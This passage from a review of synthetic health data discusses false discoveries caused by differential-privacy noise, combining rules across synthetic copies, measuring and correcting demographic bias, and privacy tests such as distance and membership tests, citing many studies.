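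Decruyenaere and colleagues therefore recommend statistical generators with a fixed form for synthetic data meant for statistical inference. They did not test diffusion or language models, though they expect the same problem with them. Their tables had few variables, which may not suit neural networks.

### False discoveries from privacy noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that removing any one patient from the original data would barely change the probability of any output. Programs achieve it by adding random noise. A smaller value of the parameter ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy and more noise.

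Montoya Perez, Movahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Does differentially private synthetic data lead to synthetic discoveries?*, tested whether this noise creates false findings. They drew two groups of patients from the same distribution, generated private synthetic data and compared the groups with the Mann–Whitney test, a common test of whether two groups differ. At the 5% significance level, the test should find a difference in only 5% of the 1,000 repetitions.

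| Generator | False discoveries |
|---|---|
| Noisy counts (perturbed histogram) | Far above 5% when ε was below 5, unless the original data were large |
| Private-PGM | Far above 5% when ε was below 5, unless the original data were large |
| MWEM | Above 5% even at ε = 10 |
| Private GAN | Very high, and higher still with weaker privacy |
| Smoothed counts (smoothed histogram) | About 5% or lower throughout |

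The perturbed histogram shows how noise can produce a false finding. The program divides a measurement into 100 ranges, counts the patients from each of two groups in each range, and adds separate noise to each of the 200 counts. In one example with 500 patients and ε = 0.1, most counts were zero before the noise was added. By a rough calculation, the noise adds about 1,800 fictitious patients, and the program then scales the total back to 500. The fictitious patients are distributed differently in the two groups, and the test treats each one as an independent observation. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were the same) was 0.90 in the original data and 0.00002 in the synthetic data.

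The smoothed histogram avoids this by adding the same number to every count, which makes both groups look alike but also hides real differences. In a test comparing body mass index in people with and without cardiovascular disease, it reliably detected the real difference only with 20,000 original patients, at least 500 synthetic ones and ε of 5 or more.

False discoveries can also make synthetic data seem better than the original at revealing real differences. In simulated prostate cancer data with real group differences, tests were often more likely to find a difference in the synthetic data than in the original. Montoya Perez and colleagues attribute this to artificial differences that were strong enough to be significant where the real ones were not.

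A private version of the Mann–Whitney test, run directly on the original data, kept false discoveries near 5% and detected real differences better than testing on synthetic data did. If a hospital knows which test a researcher needs, it can run that test and share only the result.

### Combining several synthetic copies

Another remedy is to generate several synthetic datasets, analyse each one and average the estimates. For c datasets of m patients each, the combining rule gives this average a variance of v(m/n + 1/c), where v is the average of the variances from the separate analyses. When estimating a mean, v is s²/m, so the combined variance is s²(1/n + 1/(cm)). This is the earlier formula with the patients from all the synthetic datasets counted together. With ten synthetic datasets the size of the original, the standard error is about 5% larger than with the real data, compared with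 41% for one.

El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data*, tested this rule on a colon cancer trial, a Canadian health survey and a Danish registry of colorectal cancer. They treated each dataset as a population and drew 1,000 samples of 903 to 2,625 patients, enough to detect a chosen effect 80% of the time. For each sample, they trained CTGAN and a sequential tree generator, made up to 20 synthetic copies and fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes/no outcomes. In the cancer trial, for example, they estimated how a blocked bowel at diagnosis affects five-year survival.

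With the tree generator and the combining rule, the main results for the cancer trial were close to their targets:

- The synthetic data gave the same direction and statistical significance as the real sample in more than 80% of runs.
- With five or more copies, the estimate fell within the real sample's 95% interval in more than 83% of runs, the rate expected from chance variation alone.
- About 95% of the combined intervals covered the average estimate.

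Results for the other two datasets were similar. Most measures stopped improving at around ten copies, the number the researchers recommend. Making each copy up to ten times as large as the original sample helped only slightly, as the formula predicts. Without the rule, intervals from a single synthetic dataset covered the target far less or more often than 95% of the time, and making that dataset larger artificially raised the rate of significant results.

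CTGAN did much worse on some datasets. It had large biases and low power in the cancer trial and the Canadian survey, but its interval coverage was above 95% in both. The researchers measured how often the intervals contained the average synthetic estimate, not the true value, so a generator that is wrong by the same amount every time can still have high coverage. Coverage should therefore always be read alongside bias. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CTGAN, because its software handled missing values less well, and the researchers tuned it less and acknowledge having more experience with the tree method. They examined only one effect per dataset, so the results may not hold for other analyses.

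### Training several generators

Synthetic datasets drawn from one generator share its mistakes. In *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) instead train the same type of generator several times from different random starting points and publish one dataset from each. Disagreement between the datasets gives some indication of the generator's error.

They used this approach to choose among seven types of prediction model for prostate cancer data. When they trained and tested the models on parts of the same synthetic dataset, XGBoost, a tree-based method, came first with an AUROC of 0.885, and logistic regression came fourth. On real patients, logistic regression came first at 0.869 and XGBoost fourth at 0.838. Testing on the same generator's data favoured complex models, which are better at learning patterns specific to that generator. When the researchers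 tested each model on data from the other generators, the ranking matched the one on real patients. But scores varied widely between runs, so the exact match was partly due to chance.

Averaging predictions over 20 generators also raised the mean AUROC on real data from 0.889 to 0.929, about the same as the 0.927 from training on real data. The mean covers six datasets, two of which are artificial toy problems.

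Van Breugel and colleagues studied prediction and left statistical analyses to future work. Their generators all learned from the same real patients, so a chance error in that sample appears in every dataset. Any error common to that type of generator also appears in every dataset. Training 20 neural networks also takes more computing time than training one.

### Correcting the generator for one question

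*Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2024) describes how to remove the generator's error for a chosen quantity. For an average, the hospital generates a very large synthetic sample and compares its average with the real one. If the synthetic patients are 1.5 years too old on average, the hospital subtracts 1.5 years from every synthetic age. A similar adjustment works for the effect of a treatment in a linear regression. The analyst still has to multiply the standard error by √(1 + m/n), where m is the number of synthetic patients and n is the number of real ones.

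The researchers tested this on 19,285 patients from the International Stroke Trial, which they treated as the whole population. In that population, aspirin lowered the risk of death at six months by 0.9 percentage points, so they took this as the true effect. They repeatedly drew a sample of 500 patients and generated 500 synthetic patients from it. In the first 15 repetitions, 7 of the 15 confidence intervals from ordinary synthetic data missed the true effect, even with the corrected standard error. After debiasing, all 15 contained it. Fifteen intervals are too few to show that coverage is exactly 95%. In a separate simulation, intervals for a treatment effect estimated from CTGAN data were still too narrow after debiasing.

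The main limitation is that the hospital must know the planned analysis in advance and adjust the data for it. For example, correcting the average age does not correct the link between age and death.

If researchers have some real data, they can use them to correct the synthetic data. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) warns that simply pooling the two can bias the results. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a method that combines a small set of human-labelled data with machine-labelled and fully synthetic data. The method kept valid coverage in all tests and gave narrower intervals in seven of eight tasks. Machine-labelled and synthetic data alone gave greatly biased estimates.

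### Confirming findings on real data

Hospitals often check whether synthetic data reproduces a few known results before releasing it. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that passing these checks is usually weak evidence that other analyses will be accurate. If a hospital could list every analysis in advance, it could publish the results instead of sharing synthetic data. Some generators guarantee accuracy for simple statistics, such as the share of patients with a given combination of two or three characteristics, but diffusion models and other general-purpose generators lack such guarantees.

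It is safer to develop an analysis on synthetic data and run the final version on the real records. *Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows* describes a Czech system built for developing analyses, not for drawing conclusions. Its developers checked that the same database queries ran on both the synthetic and the real system, but did not try to make the synthetic data statistically similar to the real data.

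Checking results against the real data catches false findings but not missed ones. A researcher who saw almost no effect of age on death in the CTGAN data would have no reason to ask the hospital to test for one. Other generators may miss fewer findings. In *A novel pipeline for realistic synthetic longitudinal EHR data generation*, almost every effect that was significant in the real data was also significant in the synthetic data, but their sizes were not always accurate enough for risk prediction or causal estimation.

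## How is bias in synthetic data measured?

Synthetic data can be biased against a group of patients for three reasons. The real data may already describe the group badly (inherited bias), or the generator may make that fault worse (amplified bias) or introduce a new one (new bias). Telling these apart takes more than one comparison.

### Three sources of bias

Suppose an ethnic minority makes up 12% of the people with a disease in some region, but only 6% of the patients in the local hospital's records. A generator trained on those records produces synthetic data in which the group's share is 3%. The share was halved in the hospital's records and halved again by the generator. If the records had contained the correct 12% and the generator had still produced 3%, the generator would have caused the whole shortfall.

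| Source of bias | Comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Inherited | Real data against the population |
| Amplified | Synthetic data against real data, where the real data already differ from the population in the same direction |
| New | Synthetic data against real data, where the real data match the population |

Comparing real data with the population requires outside figures, such as a census or a disease registry. The right population depends on how the data will be used. A model for one city's emergency departments should reflect the people who go to them, who may differ from the country as a whole.

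Inherited bias can also lie in what the records contain. *Synthetic data, synthetic trust* (Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard, 2025) traces it to past decisions, social inequality and the exclusion of some people from data collection. If doctors investigate chest pain less often in women, for example, the records will contain too few diagnoses of heart disease in women. A perfect generator would reproduce this error, and comparing the synthetic data with the real data would not reveal it.

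Researchers also train one model on real data and another on synthetic data, then test both on real patients from each group. If only the synthetic-trained model does badly for a group, the generator has failed to capture something about that group. If both do badly, the cause is probably in the real data, or the disease is harder to recognise in those patients. Even this test can miss bias inherited from the real data, because the test patients usually come from the same records, which contain the same wrong diagnoses.

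### Log disparity

The log-disparity score measures whether a group has the right share of the synthetic data. Bhanot, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data*, adapted it from a measure of how well clinical trials represent the population. If a group's share is p_s in the synthetic data and p_r in the real data, the score is

ln[(p_s / (1 − p_s)) / (p_r / (1 − p_r))]

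In the example, the minority makes up 6% of the real data and 3% of the synthetic data. Its score is ln[(0.03/0.97) / (0.06/0.94)] = ln(0.48), or about −0.72. A score of 0 means equal shares, and a negative score means the synthetic data under-represent the group. Bhanot and colleagues treat scores within ±0.105 (the logarithm of 0.9) as adequate and scores beyond ±0.223 (the logarithm of 0.8) as highly unequal. They adapted these limits from a US rule on employment discrimination.

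Scores from successive comparisons can be added together. Comparing the hospital's 6% with the population's 12% gives −0.76, which measures the inherited bias. Adding the generator's −0.72 gives −1.48, the score for the synthetic data against the population. Reporting only the −0.72 leaves out the inherited bias, which is more than half of the total.

Another version of the score, ln(p_s / p_r), uses proportions instead of odds. The two versions give similar scores for small groups (−0.72 with odds, −0.69 with proportions) but can differ a lot for large ones. If the share of White patients rises from 71% to 77%, the odds version gives 0.31, which is rated highly unequal, and the proportion version gives 0.08, which is rated adequate.

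Small groups also cross the limits by chance. If a synthetic dataset should contain 20 patients from some group, a perfect generator will produce 15 or fewer about 16% of the time. With 15 patients, the group scores about −0.29 and counts as highly under-represented. Bhanot and colleagues therefore add a significance test and correct it for the number of groups they examine.

They applied the score to a synthetic copy of MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. HealthGAN, a GAN designed for health records, generated the copy. The copy highly over-represented White and Asian patients and highly under-represented Black patients and patients who died. The surplus of White patients was concentrated among men aged 81 and over, which a score for White patients as a whole would not reveal.

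In a second dataset, on Americans' sleep, the shares of women, men and each age group all looked fair when considered separately. But the data included too few women aged 75 and over and too many men aged 25 to 34.

### MedEqualizer

In *MedEqualizer*, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a four-step method to try to correct such imbalances in data from three GANs trained on MIMIC-III. They used the simple version of the score.

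1. Find every combination of sex, race and age band with fewer than 150 real records.
2. Generate enough synthetic records to bring each one up to 150.
3. Discard records that fall outside the range of the real data, and batches that a classifier can easily tell from real ones.
4. Add the remaining records to the real data, train the GAN on the enlarged dataset and generate the final synthetic data from it.

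The table counts subgroups before and after. There appear to be 80 in all, because the researchers also separated patients who died from those who survived.

| Generator | Adequately represented | Highly under-represented | Highly over-represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGAN | 31 → 44 | 25 → 12 | 17 → 14 |
| HealthGAN | 25 → 47 | 24 → 13 | 26 → 15 |
| CTGAN | 22 → 31 | 21 → 16 | 32 → 26 |

The paper gives HealthGAN's final count of adequately represented subgroups as 47 in one place and 38 in another, so its gain is uncertain. Even at the higher count, more than 40% of the subgroups still had the wrong share. The paper reports no significance tests, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

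The original imbalances did not always disadvantage minorities. CTGAN produced far too many Black men who died and too few White patients who survived, especially older women. This may be because CTGAN is designed to sample rare categories more often during training.

MedEqualizer's results cover the number of patients in each group, not whether their illnesses are accurate. Salarian and colleagues left the effect on prediction models to future work. They also measured success against the original MIMIC-III data, so synthetic data with a perfect score would have the same mix of patients as one Boston hospital, including any bias in that mix.

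### Relations within a group

A synthetic dataset can include the right share of patients from a group but give them the wrong rates of disease. Suppose 10% of real patients are Black, and high blood pressure affects 50% of them and 30% of everyone else, or 32% overall. If a generator keeps that 10% share but gives high blood pressure to 32% of each group, the overall rate is correct and the log disparity for Black patients is 0. But the difference between the groups is gone, and a model trained on the data would underestimate the risk for Black patients.

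Subgroup fidelity is how closely the synthetic data match the real data within a group. Researchers can calculate most fidelity measures, including coverage and the distances between tables, separately for each group. For data over time, Bhanot and colleagues divide the resemblance between real and synthetic trends in one group by the resemblance for everyone else, then take the logarithm. The synthetic sleep data had roughly the right number of people aged 75 and over but reproduced their weekly sleep pattern much less accurately than younger people's. In another dataset, on children with autism, Asian children's trends were among the worst reproduced for several conditions, including seizures and sleep problems.

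Measured bias also depends on how the groups are chosen. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, point out that "subgroup" can mean a component of a statistical model, a rare cluster in the data, or a group that someone defined from outside, such as women over 80. A generator may reproduce every cluster and still misrepresent women over 80, because they can be spread over many clusters.

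### Combinations of traits

Synthetic data can also contain errors that appear only for combinations of traits. Koul and colleagues call the accurate preservation of these combined relationships "intersectional fidelity". In their example, obesity and poverty together make diabetes more severe. If a generator fails to reproduce this combined effect, a prediction model trained on its data may underestimate the risk for patients with both.

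Lee, Hajisharif and Johnson (2025), in *The ontological politics of synthetic data*, use the term "intersectional hallucinations" for associations that a generator invents or loses for a combination of traits. They found examples when they used CTGAN on 1990 US census data, which are not medical but have the same form as a table of patients. The real data contained one person recorded as both female and a husband, and the synthetic data contained 259. The synthetic data also contained 333 people recorded as both single and a husband or wife, and no longer included any widowed women working in technical support. The combination of age, income and sex was fairly accurate, so the data might suit a study of income but not one of marriage.

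Lee and colleagues argue that such errors are unavoidable, because synthetic data with no differences from the original would just be a copy. Developers therefore have to choose which combinations of values to protect, and they cannot check them all. A table with ten columns of five categories each has 1,125 possible pairs of values, 15,000 combinations of three and 131,250 combinations of four. A hospital could list the combinations that matter for the planned use and check those.

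### Image quality for each combination

*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of synthetic chest X-rays for each combination of age, sex and race. The rarest combinations had only 47 to 92 training images from 26 to 48 patients. The paper's generator, CompDiff, learns separate representations of age, sex and race and combines them, so it can generate an X-ray of an elderly Asian woman from what it has learned about elderly patients, Asian patients and female patients.

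To test this, the researchers removed 16 combinations from the training data, eight at a time, and compared generated images with real ones from the missing groups. CompDiff's images had a lower average distance from the real ones than those of two other generators, RoentGen-v2 and FairDiffusion, in all 16 groups when measured by RadFID, which uses medical features. CompDiff came first in 12 groups when measured by ordinary FID, but its average lead over FairDiffusion could have been due to chance. Two radiologists who did not know which generator had made each image gave CompDiff's the highest average scores for realistic anatomy and agreement with the requested findings.

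Comparing image quality between groups is harder than comparing generators, because the FID depends on sample size and can make images of a rare group seem worse than they are. After the researchers corrected for this, the same generator still came first in 41 of the 42 comparisons they checked. They could not distinguish the generators in the groups with the fewest images.

CompDiff also assumes that what it learns about separate traits applies when they are combined. If a disease looked different only in elderly Asian women, the generator could not learn that difference from data on other patients.

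### Stereotypes

Outside researchers usually cannot inspect the training data of general-purpose generators. They can compare the output with the population, but without the training data they cannot tell whether the generator inherited a bias, amplified it or introduced it.

In *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025) compared the demographics of patients in AI-generated images with those of real people. They used four commercial tools to generate 9,060 photorealistic images of patients, covering 29 diseases, and two people rated each patient's sex, age, weight and ethnicity. White people made up 87% of Adobe Firefly's patients, 78% of Midjourney's, 68% of Bing's and 28% of Meta's, compared with 20% of real patients with these diseases. Only 3% to 5% of the generated patients were overweight, compared with 32% of the general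 population, though weight is hard to judge from a face.

Some images from Adobe's and Meta's tools were medically impossible, showing women with prostate cancer. Wiegand and colleagues suggest that developers may have introduced this new bias by overcorrecting for known ones, balancing the sexes regardless of the disease. The tools date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

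*Introducing Artificial Intelligence into Surgical Practice for Cancer Care* similarly reports that every skin cancer image from ChatGPT and Gemini showed white skin. Most patients with skin cancer are White, so a small set of images might show only white skin by chance. But patients with darker skin are often diagnosed late and have worse outcomes, and leaving them out of teaching images could add to the delay.

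Diffusion models have a setting called guidance that can encourage stereotypes. Bi and colleagues explain that stronger guidance makes images match the request more closely but reduces the variety within a group. A request for an elderly woman may then produce many versions of the same typical elderly woman. Jin, Sinha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ethical Medical Image Synthesis* that synthetic medical images inevitably introduce new biases because they have no direct link to real bodies. This theoretical argument does not show how large the biases are.

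The same kind of comparison works for language models that write patient cases. A developer can ask for 1,000 cases of a disease without naming a sex or ethnicity, count the patients in each group and compare the totals with a disease registry. Only a count of this kind could show that the NHS England notes contained too many penicillin allergies. Counting would not reveal stereotypes in how the model describes people, so the developer could also request the same case twice, changing only the patient's ethnicity, and compare the symptoms, drugs and social histories.

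### Gaps in sensitivity and calibration

For outcomes, researchers calculate a model's performance separately for each group and report the gaps. Two gaps matter most for patients.

A sensitivity gap means the model misses a larger share of sick patients in one group than in another. If it finds 90% of cases among men and 80% among women, it misses 100 of every 1,000 sick men and 200 of every 1,000 sick women.

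A calibration gap means that the same predicted risk corresponds to different true risks in different groups. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of heart attack for many patients, and 10% of the White patients but 20% of the Black patients among them go on to have one. A clinic that treats only patients with a predicted risk above 15% would leave these Black patients untreated, although their true risk is above that threshold. The errors that Kuo and colleagues found within bands of neighbourhood disadvantage were also calibration errors.

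Bhanot and colleagues note that a model generally cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Researchers therefore have to say which gap they are trying to close.

### FairTabGen

In *FairTabGen*, Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues (2025) tried to build fairness into the generator's instructions. They gave GPT-4o 200 hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-III, and asked for new records that were realistic, varied and suitable for testing fairness between Black and White patients. They then trained a model on the synthetic records to predict which hospital stays would last more than four days, and tested it on real patients' records.

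The researchers measured fairness in two ways. One is the average change in the model's prediction for a patient when the patient's recorded race is switched. The other, demographic parity, is the difference between the shares of Black and White patients for whom the model predicts a long stay. A score of 0 is best for both.

| Training data | AUROC | Change when race is switched | Demographic parity gap |
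|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.851 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| DECAF (a GAN) | 0.816 | 0.097 | 0.012 |
| CLLM (a language-model method) | 0.639 | 0.081 | 0.024 |
| FairTabGen | 0.644 | 0.025 | 0.001 |

FairTabGen had the best fairness scores but a much lower AUROC than the real data. The two results may be connected, because a model that gave every patient the same prediction would score a perfect 0 on both fairness measures and have an AUROC of 0.5. Demographic parity can also be the wrong aim, because if one group does stay longer, closing the gap between the groups' predictions makes them less accurate.

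The share of Black patients rose from 18% in the real data to 49% in the synthetic data, a log disparity of about +1.46. By this measure, the dataset that gave the fairest predictions was extremely unrepresentative. Nagesh and colleagues acknowledge the skew. The extra records might help a model learn about Black patients, but they would make any estimate of how common a condition is unreliable.

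The evaluation of FairTabGen also measured the sensitivity gap between the two groups, as part of a combined score calculated after applying standard methods for removing bias. FairTabGen's score stayed closer to the real data's score than the other generators' scores did. The combined score does not measure calibration.

### Gaps in chest X-ray diagnosis

Moroianu and colleagues tested classifiers on real patients and measured gaps in their results between groups defined by combinations of traits. They used RoentGen-v2 to generate X-rays from each report in their training data, one for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, with an age close to the original patient's. They compared a classifier trained only on real X-rays with one trained first on the synthetic X-rays and then on the real ones.

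The table gives the gap between the best and worst subgroups. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a finding whom the model labels as having none.

| Test data | Subgroups | AUROC gap | Underdiagnosis gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Sex and race | 0.149 → 0.149 | 0.260 → 0.210 |
| CheXpert | Sex and race | 0.051 → 0.038 | 0.123 → 0.099 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Sex and age | 0.110 → 0.104 | 0.614 → 0.519 |
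| CheXpert | Sex and age | 0.114 → 0.085 | 0.434 → 0.346 |
| NIH | Sex and age | 0.210 → 0.168 | 0.349 → 0.269 |
| PadChest | Sex and age | 0.295 → 0.315 | 0.603 → 0.490 |

The underdiagnosis gap shrank in every comparison but remained very large between age groups. The AUROC gap by sex and race did not change at the original hospital. The AUROC gap by sex and age grew slightly on PadChest, but this may be due to chance.

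A gap can shrink because the worst group does better or because the best group does worse, so researchers should also report each group's result. Here almost every group improved. The exception among the sex and race groups was Asian women at the original hospital, whose AUROC did not change significantly. Models trained only on synthetic images had the smallest underdiagnosis gaps by sex and age but were less accurate overall.

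### When the test set has too few patients

The groups most at risk of bias are usually the hardest to test. If a model finds 16 of 20 sick patients in a small group, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so this test cannot show whether the model is worse for this group than for a majority group in which it finds 90% of sick patients.

Some researchers propose testing models on synthetic patients. For example, *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) describes using synthetic X-rays to look for gaps by sex, age, race and their combinations in a model deliberately trained on unbalanced data.

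Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, tested the use of synthetic images to detect bias on chest CT scans of patients with and without COVID-19. They compared results on 71,037 real scan slices from 746 patients, which they treated as the standard, with results on a small real test set of 187 patients and on a synthetic set as large as the standard. Ten combinations of sex and age ranked in the same order on the synthetic set as on the standard, both for sensitivity and for a combined measure of accuracy. Results on the synthetic set were closer to the standard than those on the small real set for the rarest groups, but further from it for the common ones.

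This probably overstates what a hospital could achieve. The generator was trained on 62,829 slices, most of which later became part of the standard, so its training data included many of the patients whose results it was supposed to predict. A separate program also identified the requested age band in only 33% to 37% of the synthetic scans, compared with 20% expected from guessing, so some of the synthetic "elderly" patients may not look elderly.

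### Can synthetic patients repair under-representation?

The strongest evidence that they can comes from images. In the COVID-19 study, Ibrahim and colleagues generated 40,000 slices spread evenly over sex, age band and diagnosis. They scored classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing, and reported the average over ten subgroups and the lowest subgroup score.

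| Training data | Average | Worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A balanced subset of the real slices | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 balanced synthetic slices together | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Balanced synthetic slices first, then 585 real slices | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Balancing the synthetic data seems to have helped, because a classifier trained first on synthetic slices with the same unequal mix as the real data did worse by about 0.12 on average. But the benefit depended on how the researchers used the synthetic data. Mixing the 40,000 synthetic slices with 500 real ones gave worse results than training on all the real slices, and the mixture beat that baseline only once it contained about 20,000 real slices.

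These figures need the same caution as the test-set results. The paper's description of its data implies that the researchers tested the classifiers on the same patients whose scans they had used to train the generator, which is a form of leakage. The count of 585 real slices also excludes the 62,829 needed for the generator.

*FairGen* (2026), another image study, reports improvements in combined fairness scores of 95.9% for skin images, 80.0% for chest X-rays and 35.2% for brain MRI. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting values, because halving a small gap and halving a large one both count as a 50% improvement.

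Koul and colleagues warn against relying on synthetic records to make up for missing patients. Their example is a developer who generates 1,000 records from ten Native American patients. Treating these records as a large sample assumes that a diverse population resembles those ten people. By the formula for synthetic averages, an analyst who treated the records as real patients would report a standard error about ten times too small. And if 5% of the population has some trait, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten has it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), in which case generating more records cannot restore it.

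MedEqualizer comes close to this situation. Two of its GANs cannot generate a specific type of patient on request, so Salarian and colleagues trained a separate GAN on each small subgroup. A subgroup with ten real records would have received 140 synthetic ones. The filter that discards unusual records would also tend to remove the patients who differ most from the majority.

The disagreement is narrower than it appears. Koul and colleagues limit their warning to tables of patient data and exclude images, which supply most of the evidence for the remedy. They also accept that carefully chosen synthetic examples can help balance a real dataset. The successful image generators also learned from images of other groups, not just the rare one. RoentGen-v2 produced 97,903 X-rays of Asian patients, 40 times the number of real ones, after learning what lungs and diseases look like from X-rays of all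 groups.

Synthetic data works better for an underrepresented group when the group resembles other patients in the ways that matter for the task. Fluid around a lung probably looks much the same on X-rays of Asian and White patients, so a generator can learn its appearance from one group and reproduce it in images of the other. Those images can then correct a classifier trained on too few Asian patients. Synthetic data helps less when the task is to learn about the group itself. A generator that relies on data from other patients may misrepresent how often Native American patients have a disease, how they respond to a drug and which conditions they have together.

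Even where borrowing is reasonable, it can fail for the rarest patients. RoentGen-v2's developers discarded images if a program did not identify the requested race, sex or age. After repeated attempts, they abandoned 9.4% of requests, nearly all because the race did not match, and were left with fewer images of Asian patients than of any other group. The filter may also have favoured images with the features the program most strongly associated with each race. Asian women were the only group at the original hospital that did not clearly benefit from the synthetic data.

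Developers need data from real patients in the group to check whether the remedy has worked, so they have to collect some new data in either case. Ten patients are too few to train a generator and far too few to test the result. Koul and colleagues recommend working with under-represented communities to collect more data and, until then, using outside datasets and having experts on the population check the synthetic records.

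## Does synthetic data expose the patients it was made from?

Synthetic data can expose real patients, even though no synthetic record is supposed to describe one. The risk is greatest when a generator is trained on few patients or for too long, and unusual patients are often the most exposed. The most common privacy tests, which measure how close synthetic records are to real ones, miss some serious leaks.

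### How data about no one can reveal someone

Synthetic data can expose patients most directly through memorisation, in which a generator reproduces a training patient's data exactly or almost exactly. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a company releases a generator of brain MRI scans, a user asks for an ordinary scan with slight motion blur, and the generator produces a near-replica of a real patient's scan. Even without a name attached, the anatomy in the scan can identify the patient. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers matched brain scans to patients with 100% accuracy.

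A rare combination of traits can identify someone even without a full copy of their record. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Latanya Sweeney compared news stories about people in hospital with real hospital records from Washington State. The records contained no names, but Sweeney matched 35 patients from 81 stories using details such as postcode, diagnosis and admission date. The same matching could work on synthetic data if a generator carried over such combinations, though with less certainty because a generator also invents combinations.

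An outsider can also infer a hidden attribute. Suppose someone knows a neighbour's age, town and occupation, and nearly all the synthetic patients with those values have HIV. The outsider may conclude that the neighbour has it too. Such an inference is not always a privacy breach, since research that links smoking to heart disease also reveals something about every smoker, including those who were not in the study. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends comparing predictions for people in the training data with predictions for people outside it. If an outsider's model has an AUROC of 0.9 for the first group and 0.6 for the second, the synthetic data reveal something about the individuals in the training set as well as the population.

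### Distance tests

A distance test finds the nearest real record to each synthetic one and measures how much the two differ. Small distances suggest copying, but real patients also resemble each other, so the test needs a benchmark. Researchers usually set aside some real patients whose records are not used to train the generator. The synthetic data pass if they are no closer to the training patients than the set-aside patients are. A common version compares only the 5th percentile, the distance below which the closest 5% of records fall.

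These tests can understate or overstate the risk to patients. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that an average or a 5th percentile does not show how exposed the worst-protected person is, and that the tests exaggerate the risk when many real people are alike. Two healthy 30-year-olds may have identical entries in a small table, so an exact match does not prove memorisation. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) adds that synthetic data with no matches may still not be private.

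### Membership tests

A membership test estimates whether an outsider could tell that a particular person was in the training data. In the most thorough version, an auditor trains many copies of the generator, half with the person's record and half without, and checks whether a program can tell the two sets of outputs apart. The result is an AUROC for that person. Some researchers instead report the share of training patients the test identifies without wrongly naming anyone else, because an average across patients can hide a few whom an outsider could identify with near certainty.

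When a test flags someone as having been in the training data, the chance that it is right depends on the share of candidates who really were. In most tests, half the candidates were in the data. Suppose a test flags 90% of the people who were in the data and wrongly flags 10% of those who were not. At that share, 90% of the people it flags were in the data. If only 1% of the candidates were, the figure is about 8%.

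Pilgram and colleagues also criticise the usual justification for these tests, that learning someone was in an HIV dataset would reveal their diagnosis. Most tests draw all their candidates from the same population as the training data, so every candidate would already be known to have HIV. Passing a test is also limited evidence of safety because, as *CoRTeC* (2026) notes, a stronger attack could find leakage that the simulated attacks missed.

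### Do distance tests give false comfort?

Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, ran both distance and membership tests on synthetic tables. They combined three generators with three datasets, two from censuses and one from a bank, and chose 100 unusual people in each combination. In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed the distance tests. Yet in most of the nine, the membership test had an AUROC of at least 0.6 for a substantial share of these people, and above 0.8 for some.

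The leaks extended beyond unusual people. In one combination, the researchers tested all 1,000 people in the training data. The AUROC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, although all the synthetic datasets had passed the distance tests.

The distance tests can miss a leak caused by a single rare value. In a US census dataset, only one person had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. When the training data included that person's record, 92% of CTGAN's synthetic datasets contained the value, compared with none when the record was left out. Anyone who saw the value in a synthetic dataset could infer that the person was in the training data. The distance tests missed this because country was only one of 15 columns, and the synthetic records with the value were not especially close to the real person in the others. In a hospital table, a very rare diagnosis could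 reveal a patient's presence in the same way.

Yao and colleagues found similar leaks with diffusion models. All 20 synthetic datasets passed the distance test, but on most of them a membership test that used only the output identified more than 5% of the training records with no false positives. Tests with access to the model's internals identified more than 20% on most datasets, again with no false positives. Each test included only 200 people from outside the training data, so the true false-positive rate could still be about 1.5%.

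Supporters of simpler tests reply that a membership test may assume an unrealistically capable outsider. In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2025) argue that outsiders rarely have access to the generator, and that European law considers only the means someone is reasonably likely to use. They added risk to synthetic tables by inserting real records, overtraining generators and weakening privacy protection, and found that most privacy measures rose with the risk. Five of the paper's authors work for Aindo, a synthetic-data company. Distance tests are also better at detecting inserted copies than other kinds of leak.

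The other reply is that such tests take too much computation. Yao and colleagues trained 1,000 generators to prepare the test for each person. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) describes an organisation that releases new synthetic data every week from billions of records and could not retrain many generators each time. It proposes a better distance-based estimate of membership risk instead.

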